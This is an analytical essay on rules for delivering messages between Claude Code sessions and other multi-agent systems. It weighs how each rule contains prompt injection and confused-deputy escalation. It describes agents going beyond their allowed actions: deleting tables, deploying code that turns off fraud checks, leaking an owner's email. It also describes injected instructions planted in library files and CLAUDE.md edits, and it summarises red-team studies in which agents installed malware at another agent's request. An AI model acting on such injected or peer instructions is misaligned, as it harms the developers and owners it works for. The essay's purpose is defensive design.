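Another Claude Code feature suggests a way to inform the developer without exposing B. B can request a single notice when A next becomes idle or exits. If the developer has set B to hold incoming messages, Claude Code still displays the notice in B's transcript but doesn't pass it to B's model. Claude Code could handle A's full reports the same way, letting the developer read them while keeping any injected instructions out of B's context. But the developer would have to pass useful details, such as the name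 tenant_id, to B by hand.

### Standing permissions and corrections

B's prompts protect it less than the argument assumes, because they cover only actions that the developer hasn't already allowed. Let p be the share of harmful requests that would raise a prompt in B, and r the share of those prompts that the developer refuses. If both models agree to requests equally often, B carries out 1 − pr harmful requests for every one that A carries out. If p and r are both 0.9, B carries out about a fifth as many as A. If the developer has allowed most of B's commands in advance, so that p is 0.3, and r is 0.5, B carries out 85% as many. These figures are only illustrative, and we would need experiments to find out how often people catch bad requests. The developer has probably allowed mostly low-risk commands, such as running tests, so the harmful requests that B carries out should do less damage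 on average than those that A carries out.

A downward block also leaves other ways around a refusal. Suppose a third session, C, uses permission prompts, but the developer has told it to run database commands without asking. B can ask C to delete accounts_old, and no prompt appears. The block doesn't stop this message because B and C are both prompting sessions, so the message isn't downward. B can do the same with any session that has a permission B lacks. B might also edit a migration script that A will run later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes another variant, where an agent that lacks a permission sets up a new agent to take the forbidden action for it.

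The biggest drawback of a downward block is that it also stops corrections. Suppose the developer is working in B and notices that the migration is assigning payments to the wrong tenants. The quickest response is to have B tell A to stop. If A is open in another window, the developer can switch to it and give the instruction there. But if A is a non-interactive session, it can't show an approval dialog. By default, Claude Code holds B's message for five minutes and then drops it unless someone changes A's mode or settings first, and A keeps writing wrong records. A held message is least likely to get through when nobody is watching the agent, which is when corrections matter most.

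Even if the correction arrives, A can't be sure that it came from the developer, because Claude Code labels it as a message from another session and B's model wrote the words. Both "Stop the migration" and "delete accounts_old" could be the developer's order or B's own idea. A rule based only on direction would block both messages or allow both.

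## The case for delivering only between agents of the same class

Claude Code's default, which can be called the matching-class rule or class parity, holds messages between A and B in both directions, so nobody has to decide which direction is more dangerous. Anthropic's documentation states the rule without giving reasons, so anyone defending it has to supply their own.

### The default and its six cases

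Anthropic added messaging between sessions in Claude Code 2.1.224, released for macOS and Linux on 7 August 2026, according to MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS*. Crosley checked the documentation that August and described the default rule in a developer's guide, *Cross-Session Messaging in Claude Code*. Anthropic's documentation gave the same rule in November 2026.

When a message arrives, the receiving session's software first checks for a setting that determines how to handle it. If there is none, the software compares the two sessions' permission modes. A prompting session accepts a message unless its sender identifies itself as bypassing prompts, while a bypassing session holds a message unless its sender identifies itself as bypassing too. So if a sender doesn't state its class, a prompting session accepts its message and a bypassing session holds it.

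| Sender | Prompting receiver | Bypassing receiver |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| States that it prompts | Delivered | Held |
| States that it bypasses prompts | Held | Delivered |
| States no class | Delivered | Held |

Claude Code holds a message for approval when either the sender says it bypasses prompts or the receiver bypasses them, but not both. Between sessions that state their class, the rule is symmetric, because swapping sender and receiver never changes the result. But Claude Code treats a sender that states nothing as a prompting session. It delivers that sender's message at once to B, which prompts, and holds it for approval at A, which bypasses prompts. For undeclared senders, then, the rule protects the session that would act without asking, as a downward block would. If the undeclared sender is in fact bypassing prompts, its message still reaches B without approval.

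An undeclared sender might be a script that posts text to a session's inbox. Claude Code makes an exception for programs that the receiving session started. If session A launches a test script that reports back to it, Claude Code delivers the report without approval, provided it can verify where the report came from. Otherwise, A holds the report like any other message with no stated class.

Developers might not expect how two permission modes are classed. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, counts as prompting. According to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Two new sessions on those plans can therefore usually message each other without a hold. Plan mode, in which Claude draws up a plan and asks the developer to approve it, counts as bypassing in an interactive terminal session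 where the developer has made bypassing available, presumably because such a session can then carry out its plan without prompts.

### What happens to A's message

A identifies itself as bypassing prompts when it sends B the news about tenant_id, so B's software holds the message. If A is an interactive session on the same machine, Anthropic's software shows a notice in A that B is holding the message.

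A dialog in B's terminal shows the developer the sender's name and a preview of the message. If the developer approves, the software delivers that message, but A's next one will need its own approval. B's model reads the text between two tool calls, or starts a new turn if it was idle. The software drops the message if the developer denies it, dismisses the dialog or doesn't answer within the default five minutes. A second notice in A shows whether B's software delivered the message, the developer denied it or it expired.

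This dialog is harder to answer well than a permission prompt, which shows the developer a command whose effects they can judge. Here the developer sees text and has to judge what B might do after reading it. The note about tenant_id looks harmless no matter what A has been reading.

According to Crosley, a developer can change the deadline to one minute or ten, or remove it. The dialog for a background session stays open while no terminal is attached, and the developer gets a full five minutes after attaching one. Claude Code can't show the dialog in the VS Code extension or the desktop app, so a held message stays held until the deadline passes. A session holds at most 100 messages and then drops the oldest.

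Claude Code checks held messages again if the receiver changes class. Suppose the developer gets tired of approving B's commands and switches B to bypassing while A's message is still waiting. Both sessions now bypass prompts, so Claude Code delivers the message and shows a notice. The developer never approved the message, and it reaches B just as B loses the prompts that might have stopped a bad action. This happens because the rule is based only on the two classes, not on how much harm B could do.

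### Settings that replace the default

A developer can override the default with the crossSessionInbound setting, which has three values that apply regardless of the agents' supervision classes. With "accept", the software delivers every message. With "hold", it shows a notice for each message but keeps the text from the model, with no deadline, until an "accept" applies. With "refuse", it drops every message, including any it was already holding.

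According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks for a value first in the settings an organisation manages, then in a command-line flag for the one session, then in the user's own settings, and applies the first it finds. A settings file in the project folder can make the result stricter but never looser, so a stranger's repository can't open B's inbox. If someone mistypes a value, Claude Code holds messages, or refuses them if the mistake is in the organisation's settings. Before version 2.1.248, it ignored mistyped values without warning, so a developer who meant to refuse messages could have been running on the default.

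A developer can use these settings to build either of the one-directional rules. If every bypassing session starts with "accept" and the prompting sessions keep the default, B's messages reach A at once, while A's messages to B are blocked until approved. This is an upward block with an option to approve. Reversing the settings produces a downward block. Anthropic advises setting "accept" on workers that must take messages unattended, which produces the first arrangement for any such worker that bypasses prompts.

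### Two rankings in opposite orders

One argument for the matching-class rule combines the two one-directional arguments. Suppose one designer ranks sessions by supervision and forbids any message from a lower session to a higher one. A second designer ranks them by power to act unchecked and forbids the same thing. Write v(x) for a session's supervision and p(x) for its power. A message from s to t then has to pass two tests:

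- v(s) ≥ v(t), for the designer who worries about what the sender has read
- p(s) ≥ p(t), for the designer who worries about what the receiver can do

If more supervision always means less power, the second test is the same as v(s) ≤ v(t). A message then passes both tests only if v(s) = v(t), so the two sessions must belong to the same class. (Biba's condition for two programs that call each other and wait for answers has the same form.) Neither designer has to persuade the other, because the system delivers only messages that neither objects to.

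The derivation requires the rankings by supervision and by power to be exact opposites, and they aren't always. Suppose A's database account can only read a test copy, while B can change the live database and the developer has let B run most commands without asking. A then has less supervision and less power than B. Both designers would forbid A's messages to B and allow B's messages to A. This case supports blocking messages only from less supervised agents to more supervised ones, but Claude Code would still hold B's messages to A, because it compares only permission modes.

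The derivation also works badly with finer rankings. Twelve sessions make 132 ordered pairs of sender and receiver. If the sessions are split into two classes of six, 60 of those pairs (45%) can exchange messages freely. The number falls to 36 with three levels of four sessions, and to 24 (18%) with four levels of three. A designer who measured supervision precisely would therefore hold messages between nearly all pairs. Claude Code avoids this by having only two classes, but each class then contains very different sessions. For example, a session that sends every command to a person is in the same class as one that sends its commands to a classifier.

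Giving both designers a veto makes most sense when nobody knows how the danger from A's reading compares with the danger from A's freedom, and when a hold causes little delay, as when the developer is looking at B's terminal and can approve the tenant_id message in a few seconds. If the danger from A's reading is far smaller, the first designer's veto stops useful messages for little benefit.

### Containment and simplicity

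The matching-class rule also limits how far injected text can spread through messages. Suppose one of the same twelve sessions, six prompting and six bypassing, is compromised, and every session that reads the injected text passes it on. Text that starts in a prompting session can reach all eleven others under an upward block, because it can move down to the bypassing sessions, and text that starts in a bypassing session can do the same under a downward block. Under the matching-class rule, text can reach only the five other sessions in the class where it starts, unless the developer approves a message that carries it to the other class.

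Crosley describes the defaults as a quarantine for bypassing sessions, which fits this argument. But the quarantine doesn't cover files that A leaves for B to open. It also doesn't protect one bypassing session from another, and a bypassing sender that doesn't state its class can still reach B.

The rule is also simple. The software checks only the class of each session, without interpreting the message or tracking which session assigned the other its work. A developer who understands the two classes can usually predict whether a message will get through, and can see why one didn't.

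The exceptions complicate the rule. Suppose the developer has made bypassing available in B and switches B from its usual prompts to plan mode. B now counts as a bypassing session, so messages from the developer's other prompting sessions, which used to arrive freely, wait for approval, while A's messages arrive at once. A developer who sees plan mode as the cautious choice would expect the opposite.

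### A comparison with invented numbers

To compare the four pairings, we can estimate the expected harm of a message as a product of four factors:

harm = chance the message is bad × chance the receiver follows it × chance nobody stops it × damage

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of messages from prompting sessions are bad, and 2% of those from bypassing sessions, because nobody was watching the sender. Receivers of both kinds follow 30% of bad messages. The resulting action always goes ahead in a bypassing session. In a prompting session it goes ahead 40% of the time, either because the developer had already allowed that kind of command or because they approve it by mistake. The damage takes 20 hours to repair in a bypassing session and 10 hours in a prompting one, where the commands allowed in advance are mostly low-risk.

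| Sender → receiver | Bad | Followed | Not stopped | Damage | Harm per 1,000 messages | Default |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Prompting → prompting | 1% | 30% | 40% | 10 hours | 12 hours | Delivered |
| Bypassing → prompting | 2% | 30% | 40% | 10 hours | 24 hours | Held |
| Prompting → bypassing | 1% | 30% | 100% | 20 hours | 60 hours | Held |
| Bypassing → bypassing | 2% | 30% | 100% | 20 hours | 120 hours | Delivered |

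The default delivers the safest and the most dangerous kinds of message, and holds the two kinds in between. If the developer's sessions send 1,000 messages of each kind, the total harm without any holds is 216 hours. If the developer rejects every bad message that the software holds, the default prevents 84 hours of harm and requires the developer to make 2,000 decisions. Holding only messages between bypassing sessions would prevent 120 hours of harm and require 1,000 decisions.

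Different numbers would change the size of these gaps, but they can't rescue the rule as long as the harm depends on one factor for the sender and another for the receiver. Let a and b be the chances that a message from a bypassing and a prompting session is bad. Let g and h be the harm that a bad message does, on average, in a bypassing and a prompting session. The two crossing pairings then have harms ah and bg, and the two within-class pairings have harms ag and bh. Multiplying each pair gives

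ah × bg = ag × bh

Because the two products are equal, the cross-class pairings can't both be more harmful than both within-class pairings. So holding every message above a set level of harm would not produce the default, whatever the level.

This is a problem for the argument from two rankings. Its first designer believes that bypassing sessions are worse sources, so a > b, and its second believes that they are more dangerous receivers, so g > h. If both are right, ag is the largest of the four harms, and messages between two bypassing sessions are the most dangerous. But each designer tests only whether a message moves up their own ranking, so neither objects to messages between sessions of the same class.

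If bypassing sessions were cleaner sources than prompting ones, perhaps because the developer runs them only on reviewed code, messages from B to A would be the worst. Messages from A to B would be the safest, and holding them would make little sense.

Defending the default therefore requires a reason that depends on the combination of sender and receiver, not just on how reliable the sender is or how dangerous the receiver is.

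### Non-escalation

Whether a sender gains freedom by messaging another session depends on the pairing. Suppose D is another bypassing session, which deploys the payments service. If injected text has taken over A, the attacker can already make A delete tables without asking anyone. Getting A to message D gives the attacker a second session that can act without asking, but no new kind of freedom. B does gain a new kind of freedom by messaging A, because A can act for it without asking, as it did when it deleted accounts_old.

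Let F(x) be the set of actions that session x can take without a person's approval. A message from s to t can increase the sender's freedom only if F(t) contains an action that F(s) doesn't. If permission mode alone determines F, then F(A) = F(D), and a message from A to D can't increase A's freedom. A message from B to A can increase B's freedom, because F(A) is larger than F(B), and this is the confused deputy problem applied to supervision.

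On this view, the 120 hours in the table are misleading because they include harm that A could have done without D. If A needed D for only a tenth of that harm, messages between bypassing sessions add 12 hours per 1,000, well below the 60 for messages from prompting sessions to bypassing ones.

But the same reply also undermines the hold on A's messages to B. F(B) is smaller than F(A), so those messages don't escalate anything. The same discount reduces their harm from 24 hours to 2.4, so a designer has little reason to hold them. Non-escalation by itself supports only a downward block. Defending the whole default also requires the earlier argument that A's unchecked text makes B less reliable.

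Crosley calls the default's asymmetry deliberate and explains it by the principle that "a message must not ride a permissive session's authority". He connects this to version 2.1.222, released three days earlier, in which Anthropic made auto mode's classifier review each message before a session sends it. The principle explains well why Claude Code holds B's message to A, since B might otherwise use A's freedom. It explains the hold on A's message to B less well, because B would still act under its own permissions. The principle covers that hold only if it also means that B shouldn't give A's words more weight because A acts freely. The principle is Crosley's interpretation, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it in the documentation.

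Non-escalation also assumes that the sender wants to do harm. Suppose A mistakenly tells D that the backup is complete, and D deletes the old records. A could always have deleted those records itself, but it was never going to. The message caused all of the damage, so a discount for what A could have done alone doesn't apply. For honest mistakes, the figure for messages between bypassing sessions remains close to the full product in the table.

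Even an attacker can do more harm with a second session, though perhaps not a new kind of harm. If the developer notices A behaving strangely and closes it, D still continues with whatever A asked for.

### Sessions with different credentials

The argument fails when two sessions of the same class have access to different things. Suppose A's credentials work only on a test database, while D holds the key that deploys code to the live payments service. A reads an instruction in the library's file to get a change that turns off fraud checks into the live service. A can't do this alone, so it tells D that the migration has passed every test and that D should deploy the branch. Both sessions bypass prompts, so Claude Code delivers the message at once, and D deploys the branch without asking.

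Here F(D) contains an action that F(A) doesn't, even though the sessions are in the same class. A could have done almost none of the harm alone, so the discount almost disappears. With the invented numbers, when A could have done less than half of the harm alone, messages between bypassing sessions are more harmful than messages from prompting sessions to bypassing ones. Standing permissions can create the same difference between two prompting sessions, as they did between B and C.

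On a single machine, the two agents' credentials may differ less than they appear to. Claude Code accepts local messages only from sessions under the same user account, so A may be able to read D's key if it is in an ordinary file. A is less likely to be able to read it if the developer gave the key only to D's process, or if the two sessions run on different machines.

Remote Control, a feature that connects a session to the user's other devices through Anthropic's servers, lets messages cross between machines. In a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's documentation, one commenter complained that messaging "totally breaks sandbox / VM isolation" when Remote Control is on. That overstates the problem, since Anthropic rules out messages between a container and its host, and a receiving session still applies its own permissions. But the commenter is right that a developer may have put two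 sessions on separate machines so that one couldn't reach what the other can. If both sessions bypass permission prompts and report that they do, the default lets a message through.

Anthropic has closed one small gap of this kind in Claude Code. Before version 2.1.251, if a message mentioned a file with an @ sign and started a new turn, Claude Code attached that file from the receiving machine. A sender could therefore put a file into the receiver's context without the receiver's model opening it. Now the model gets only the file's name and has to open the file with its own tools, subject to its own permissions.

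A developer can turn on a setting called isolatePeerMachines, off by default, that requires approval before any message leaves the machine, even from a session that bypasses every other prompt. The boundary between machines often coincides with a difference in credentials, unlike the boundary between the two supervision classes.

A and D have no equivalent on the same machine. If the developer sets D to "hold", messages pile up until an "accept" applies, which releases them all at once. To approve A's messages one at a time, the developer would have to put D in a prompting mode. D would then also show permission prompts for its own work, and its messages to other bypassing sessions would wait for approval.

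## The case for deciding by relationship or by content

A and D share a permission mode, so a developer who wants to approve A's messages to D one at a time needs a rule about those two sessions rather than about permission modes. Cases like this suggest that supervision class is the wrong thing to check. Instead, a system can deliver every message but give none of them any authority, or a person can decide, for each pair of agents, whether one may message the other.

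### Open delivery without authority

Developers already let agents read text that nobody has vetted. B reads log files without anyone approving them first, even when the program that wrote them ran without permission prompts. If A's message carries no authority to instruct B or to approve anything on the developer's behalf, B can read it the same way, as evidence about the state of the database.

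Alumia's *Peer messaging* describes a platform where any agent can message any other in the same project, and no agent coordinates the rest. For example, a research agent might write its findings to a shared document while a writing agent drafts from them and messages whoever asked for the draft. Alumia chose this design for speed, since in a hierarchy one slow agent can hold up all the agents above it. However, Alumia doesn't specify what authority a message has, so the design covers only the delivery half of the approach.

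In Claude Code, Anthropic puts the same four limits on every delivered message, whatever the sender's permission mode, but each limit leaves a gap.

| Limit on a delivered message | Enforced by | What can still happen |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| It can't approve anything | Software, when a prompt is waiting for an answer | B's model believes a claim that the developer has approved something |
| It can't change configuration | An instruction to B's model | B's model ignores the instruction |
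| Commands in its text don't run | Software | B's model takes the same action with its own tools |
| Permission prompts still fire | Software | B takes an action that the developer allowed in advance |

Suppose A falsely tells B that the developer has approved a deployment. A's message can't answer a permission prompt, but if the developer has already let B deploy without asking, only B's model can stop the deployment. D skips prompts, so its model is the only check on almost every action. Claude Code still won't execute a command in A's message, but D's model can run the same command itself.

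The limit on configuration matters because a configuration change can give A's words authority they lacked as a message. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. If A's message gets B to add a line to that file, Claude Code will read the line in later sessions as part of the developer's instructions, with nothing to show that it came from A. The developer may catch the edit at a permission prompt, but not if they let B edit files without asking.

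### What model makers tell their models

"No authority" also depends on how a model treats text from an agent it doesn't work for. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* assigns authority by a party's role in the conversation, not by whether it is a person or a machine. A didn't give B its job, so A isn't one of B's principals and can't give it orders. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if it is courteous too, and can treat it with suspicion if it becomes adversarial.

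B should still consider A's requests. In Anthropic's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but it should take their presence into account when deciding what to do for the user. If A asks B to rerun the payments tests, B may do so because the developer wants working payments code. The developer would see the same test run if B had simply obeyed A.

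Anthropic also lets Claude judge how much to trust what it reads. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool and should be more sceptical of an unreliable website. Each sentence in A's message could deserve trust or scepticism, depending on whether it comes from A's own work or from the library's file.

In the same document, Anthropic says it makes most sense to use clear rules instead of judgement when errors have serious consequences, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Anthropic wrote this about Claude's behaviour, not message delivery, but planted text in A's message fits these conditions well, so they give some support for deciding in software which messages B's model sees.

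Anthropic acknowledges that roles can be unclear when several models work together and expects to give more detailed guidance. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* treats one rule as important enough to belong in the constitution itself, which is that Claude should follow instructions only from its principals and believe information only from sources it trusts.

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the order of authority in its Model Spec has been root, system, developer, user and guideline since September 2025, and the notes on the August 2026 version mention no change to it. Another agent has no level of its own in this order. OpenAI also trains its models to give tool output less priority than anything from the system, the developer or the user. A's text would therefore have little authority if B's software presented it as tool output,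 and much more if the software presented it as a user message.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to treat any instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information by default. OpenAI relaxed this somewhat in October 2025, clarifying that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. For instance, if the developer tells B to follow A's migration notes, an instruction in those notes gets its authority from the developer. The exception is sensible, but an attacker can exploit it by planting an instruction that looks like one the developer would want B to follow.

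Neither company can guarantee that a model will follow these rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. Open delivery is therefore only as safe as the receiving model's resistance to bad messages, which researchers can test.

### Acceptance as the receiver's decision

Promise theory, which the computer scientist Mark Burgess began to develop in the mid-2000s to describe networks of independent computers, gives a reason to leave the decision to the receiver. Its basic principle is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. A can promise to send B news of the migration, but it can't promise that B will read the news or act on it. B has to promise separately to accept it, so even an order from A is only an offer that B may decline. If A offers the set of messages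 S and B promises to accept the set R, only the messages in both sets, S ∩ R, pass between them.

This principle determines who should decide but not how, and it needs adjusting for language models. B's model has to read a message to decide whether to accept it, and by then any injected text is already in its context. B's software therefore has to decide for it, as Claude Code's does, using information such as the sender's name or class.

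The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents from different makers, also leaves much of the decision to the receiver. Under its specification, each agent publishes a description of itself that lists the ways callers can authenticate. The caller sends its credentials with the web request, outside the message. The receiving server verifies them, then applies its own policies to decide what the caller may do.

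The A2A specification has no field for how closely a person supervises the sender. Developers could put this information in the free-form metadata or define an extension for it, but other receivers might not understand or trust it. A2A messages have a role field, which labels a calling agent's messages "user". If the receiving software passed that label straight to its model, another company's agent would get the authority of a user.

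### Granting each link separately

In the second approach, a person decides which agents may message which. NanoClaw is software that runs each agent in its own container and connects agents to chat apps. One NanoClaw agent can message another only if a database entry permits it, and each entry covers one direction. When an agent creates a helper, NanoClaw adds an entry for each direction so the helper can reply, but it doesn't connect the helper to any other agent. If a supervisor creates a manager and the manager creates workers, the workers can message the manager but not the supervisor until someone adds that link.

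NanoClaw also offers what the developer wanted for A and D. An operator can have it hold every message from one agent to another until a named person approves it. The suggested use is for an agent that might pass on text an attacker has influenced. The hold applies in one direction only. Agents have no access to the command that removes it, so injected text can't get an agent to lift it.

*Agent Permissions* explains that on Trinity, a platform from Ability.ai, an agent can always call the agents it spawned, but a spawned agent needs a grant to call its parent. A parent can also run any skill (a stored procedure for a particular task) on an agent it spawned without a grant. When a caller does need a grant, that grant covers the skills in the other agent's own repository, but the caller needs a further grant for each skill that an administrator has added from a shared library.

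| System | Creator to the agent it created | Created agent to its creator | Two agents with the same creator |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Alumia | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| NanoClaw | Allowed | Allowed | Needs a grant |
| Trinity | Allowed, with every skill | Needs a grant | Needs a grant |

Trinity's defaults resemble the constitution's rule that a directing agent may instruct its subagents but treats their answers as information. This makes sense as a rule about authority, because the parent assigned the work, but it does much less to keep injected text away from the parent. In Trinity, permission to call an agent includes permission to read its work. Suppose B spawns a helper to read the third-party library. The helper can't call B without a grant, but B can read the helper's output, including any text in it that the library's author planted.

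In Claude Code, the kinds of messages two sessions can exchange also depend on their relationship. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, in which one session leads and launches the others, and the members can message each other directly. Team members can exchange structured messages, such as shutdown requests, while independent sessions can send each other only plain text. A teammate can also send a structured message asking the lead to approve its plan, but Claude Code grants the approval immediately, without the lead looking at the plan. Permission prompts still apply to whatever the teammate does next.

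### Acting for the person behind the request

Deciding by relationship can also mean considering the person an agent is working for, which helps with the confused deputy problem. When one Trinity agent calls another on someone's behalf, Trinity records that person. If that person has access to the second agent, the second agent works at their level of access. If not, it usually works at the level of an ordinary shared user. Trinity allows the owner's full level only when the first agent's owner also owns the second agent or is an administrator.

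This is close to Hardy's remedy of carrying out a request under the requester's authority. That remedy was hard to apply to A because software can't tell which text led the model to a given command. Trinity avoids the problem by limiting everything the second agent does in response to the call. But the second agent can send itself a task during that work, and Trinity doesn't apply its skill check to the new task. *Agent Permissions* acknowledges this gap and advises, "Grant permissions only to agents you would trust with B's skills."

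The approach suits a company whose agents serve people with different rights. It wouldn't have saved accounts_old, because A and B both work for the developer, who is entitled to delete the table.

### A household with ten agents

*Agent-to-Agent Communications* describes a household that runs ten agents on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents. The main agent handles the owner's private messages. Restricted agents, which have fewer tools, talk to family members and group chats. In an early version, a restricted agent messaged the main agent, which then read the owner's private email on its behalf, and the emails ended up in the restricted agent's session. The main agent was a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

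The household turned messaging off and later restored it with more controls. OpenClaw now attaches a provenance tag to each message that identifies the sending session and that agents can't forge. However closely the sender is supervised, the main agent's instructions require it to treat such messages as requests from family members, not from the owner, and never to run commands for a restricted agent if they reach private data.

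The household also uses software to keep restricted agents away from the email tools, limit the commands they can run and stop them from creating subagents. *Agent-to-Agent Communications* credits two of these controls with blocking the route the emails took. That seems too strong, because the controls limit what the restricted agents can do themselves, but in the incident the main agent read the email with its own access. The main agent still needs an instruction not to share the owner's email, so presumably it can still read it. That instruction is mainly what protects the email from a repeat.

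The household ran six tests on 2 March 2026 and two more on 23 March, and its agents passed all eight. In one test, a tester told a restricted agent to ask for the owner's latest bank email and to claim that the owner had requested it. The agent refused to send the request or to lie about where it came from. In another, an email in a family member's name asked the mail agent to have the main agent forward a bank statement. The mail agent took no action.

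These results are encouraging about the first agent in the chain. But because that agent refused each time, no hostile message reached the main agent, which received only a request for the date. The tests therefore don't show whether the main agent would follow instructions from a restricted agent that had already been taken over.

*Agent-to-Agent Communications* accepts that a restricted agent might still persuade the main agent to share private data, but rates the risk as low, partly because a family member could already text the owner and ask for the data. However, the owner would decide whether to share it in reply to a text, whereas the main agent decides when a restricted agent asks.

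### Rules about content

A system could also decide by a message's content. It might let A send B information but hold any message that makes a request, gives an instruction or claims to authorise an action. But a statement of fact, such as B's remark about accounts_old, can have the same effect as a request.

Trinity shows how easily a change of wording can defeat such a rule. It blocks any message that contains a library skill's name with a slash in front if the sender has no grant for that skill, even if the message only mentions the skill. The same message gets through without the slash. Trinity therefore checks again when the receiving agent's model tries to load the skill. This second check also catches "please pay the invoice", because it applies to what the agent does, not how the request is worded. It doesn't work for agents that run on Gemini or Codex, so Trinity checks those agents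 only for skills that a message names.

Fixed formats are safer because they leave little room for an instruction. Claude Code's notice that a session has gone idle is almost a fixed format, but Anthropic lets it include a one-line status from the session's last turn, which is long enough to contain an injected instruction. Claude Code omits the status if the developer has set the watched session to hold messages. B could learn from a format this narrow that A has finished, but not what the new column is called.

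### Twelve agents and 132 decisions

Granting each link separately requires many decisions. With n agents there are n(n − 1) directed links, so a developer with twelve agents has 132 to decide, and a thirteenth agent adds 24 more. Automatic links between creators and the agents they create help only a little. If all twelve agents descend from a single one, there are eleven such pairs. NanoClaw opens 22 links for them and leaves 110 to decide, while Trinity opens 11 and leaves 121. The developer can leave the other links closed, but then useful news doesn't get through until someone notices the missing link.

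Closed links don't necessarily contain an attack either. In NanoClaw's arrangement, a worker that can't message the supervisor can still message the manager, which can pass the text on. If all twelve agents relay whatever they read, injected text that starts in any of them can reach the other eleven. Under the matching-class rule with two classes of six, it can reach five. NanoClaw doesn't limit how many times agents can pass a message along, but Trinity refuses calls that are too deep in a chain.

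Few developers will think carefully about 110 links. Trinity has buttons to allow or deny all of an agent's outgoing links. When its stricter rule for library skills took effect, it listed every call from the previous 30 days that the rule would now refuse, with a button to grant each one. This limits the decisions to links that agents use. But a call caused by injected text would appear on the list with the same button, and an administrator who wanted to get everything working again might approve it.

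Sorting agents into groups takes far fewer decisions than ruling on each link separately. With one rule for each direction between groups and one for messages within each group, k groups need k² rules, however many agents there are, so two groups need four rules and three need nine. The systems that grant links separately already use groups in places. NanoClaw lets the first agent in a new installation create others freely, but by default it treats all other agents as possible victims of prompt injection and asks a person to approve any agents they create. The OpenClaw household sorts its agents by role, and its messaging settings list seven agents by name instead of the 42 directed links among them.

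Even systems that decide by relationship therefore end up with defaults for classes of agents, though they define those classes by role or access rather than permission mode. Claude Code would have trouble using such classes by default. Anthropic intends cross-session messaging for independent sessions that the developer starts, so none of A, B and D created another, and a rule based on who created whom would treat every pair alike. The developer could label each session by what it reads and which credentials it holds. For twelve sessions in three groups, that would take twelve labels and nine rules, or 21 decisions. The developer would have to make them before the first message arrived, whereas Claude Code can compare permission modes without extra labels.

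## How well a supervised receiver withstands a bad message

A bad message from A harms B's work only if B's model acts on it and the developer then fails to stop the action. The earlier comparison of the four pairings used invented numbers for both steps: models follow 30% of bad messages, and the developer fails to stop the resulting action in a prompting session 40% of the time. If the real rates are much lower, developers can let A message B freely at little risk, but if they are much higher, B's prompts aren't enough and A's messages need a gate. There is a fair amount of experimental evidence on how models respond to bad messages, but very little on how often developers stop the resulting actions.

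### Do models obey other agents?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025) reports attempts to get 18 models to install malware on a test machine by three routes. In the first, the request was in the user's own prompt. In the second, it was hidden in a document that the model looked up to answer a harmless question. In the third, one agent read the hidden text and passed the request to a second agent that could run commands. The first route worked on 17 models, the second on 15 and the third on all 18. Llama 4 had resisted the first two routes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had resisted the second, but all three installed the malware when another agent asked.

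Lupinacci and colleagues' 100% figure is the share of models that installed the malware at least once in up to 18 attempts (six wordings, with up to three runs each). If the attempts were independent, a model that complied only 15% of the time would have about a 95% chance of being included in that figure over 18 attempts. Their results for single wordings are more informative. The most effective wording succeeded 78% of the time through a document and 100% of the time through another agent, so the counting method alone doesn't explain the gap between the two routes.

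This result may come from the second agent's job, though. That agent existed only to carry out whatever the first one sent, so refusing would have meant not doing its job. The experiment is closer to a manager directing a subagent than to A writing to B, because B has its own developer and task, and Claude Code tells B's model that A's text doesn't come from the user.

A smaller test in the same work supports this reading. Three of the models received a tool that could run only a network diagnostic. The attack still worked when it came from the user or a document, but not when it came from another agent, the most dangerous route in the main experiment. It failed there because the receiving agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. When the tool was instead a program with an option for running other commands, the attack worked on all three models, even through another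 agent.

Some of this obedience also has nothing to do with agents. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested six newer models on openly harmful tasks with no other agent involved. Every model complied fully at least 14% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the most cautious, refused only 59% of the tasks. Experiments on messages between agents need this kind of baseline, or researchers will blame the channel when the model would have accepted the same request from anyone.

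### Wording and timing

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tried to separate the effects that a test like this mixes together. They sent 30 harmful requests to four small models in several forms. One was the plain request, and another disguised it as routine operational work. They also gave the disguised request to a planning model and passed its output to the receiver, either as an ordinary user message or with a note that the planner had validated and approved the task. These are the shares of requests with which each model complied:

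| Receiving model | Plain request | Disguised as routine work | Planner's output | Planner's output, marked as approved |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 64% | 41% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 26% | 26% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 23% | 28% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 36% | 50% | 41% | 57% |

The note of approval made Gemini and DeepSeek more compliant, barely affected GPT, and made Claude less compliant. Routine wording had a more consistent effect. When Liu and colleagues added 84 scenarios from other benchmarks, this disguise still raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points in every model except Claude, where the effect disappeared. Compliance fell sharply when they told the receiver to evaluate the task independently. Claude Code's notice about where a message came from may help B in a similar way.

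The models in this experiment had no tools and could do no damage. Another model judged whether each answer complied, and its compliance rates were 13 to 28 points higher than those of two alternative judges. The differences between columns are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

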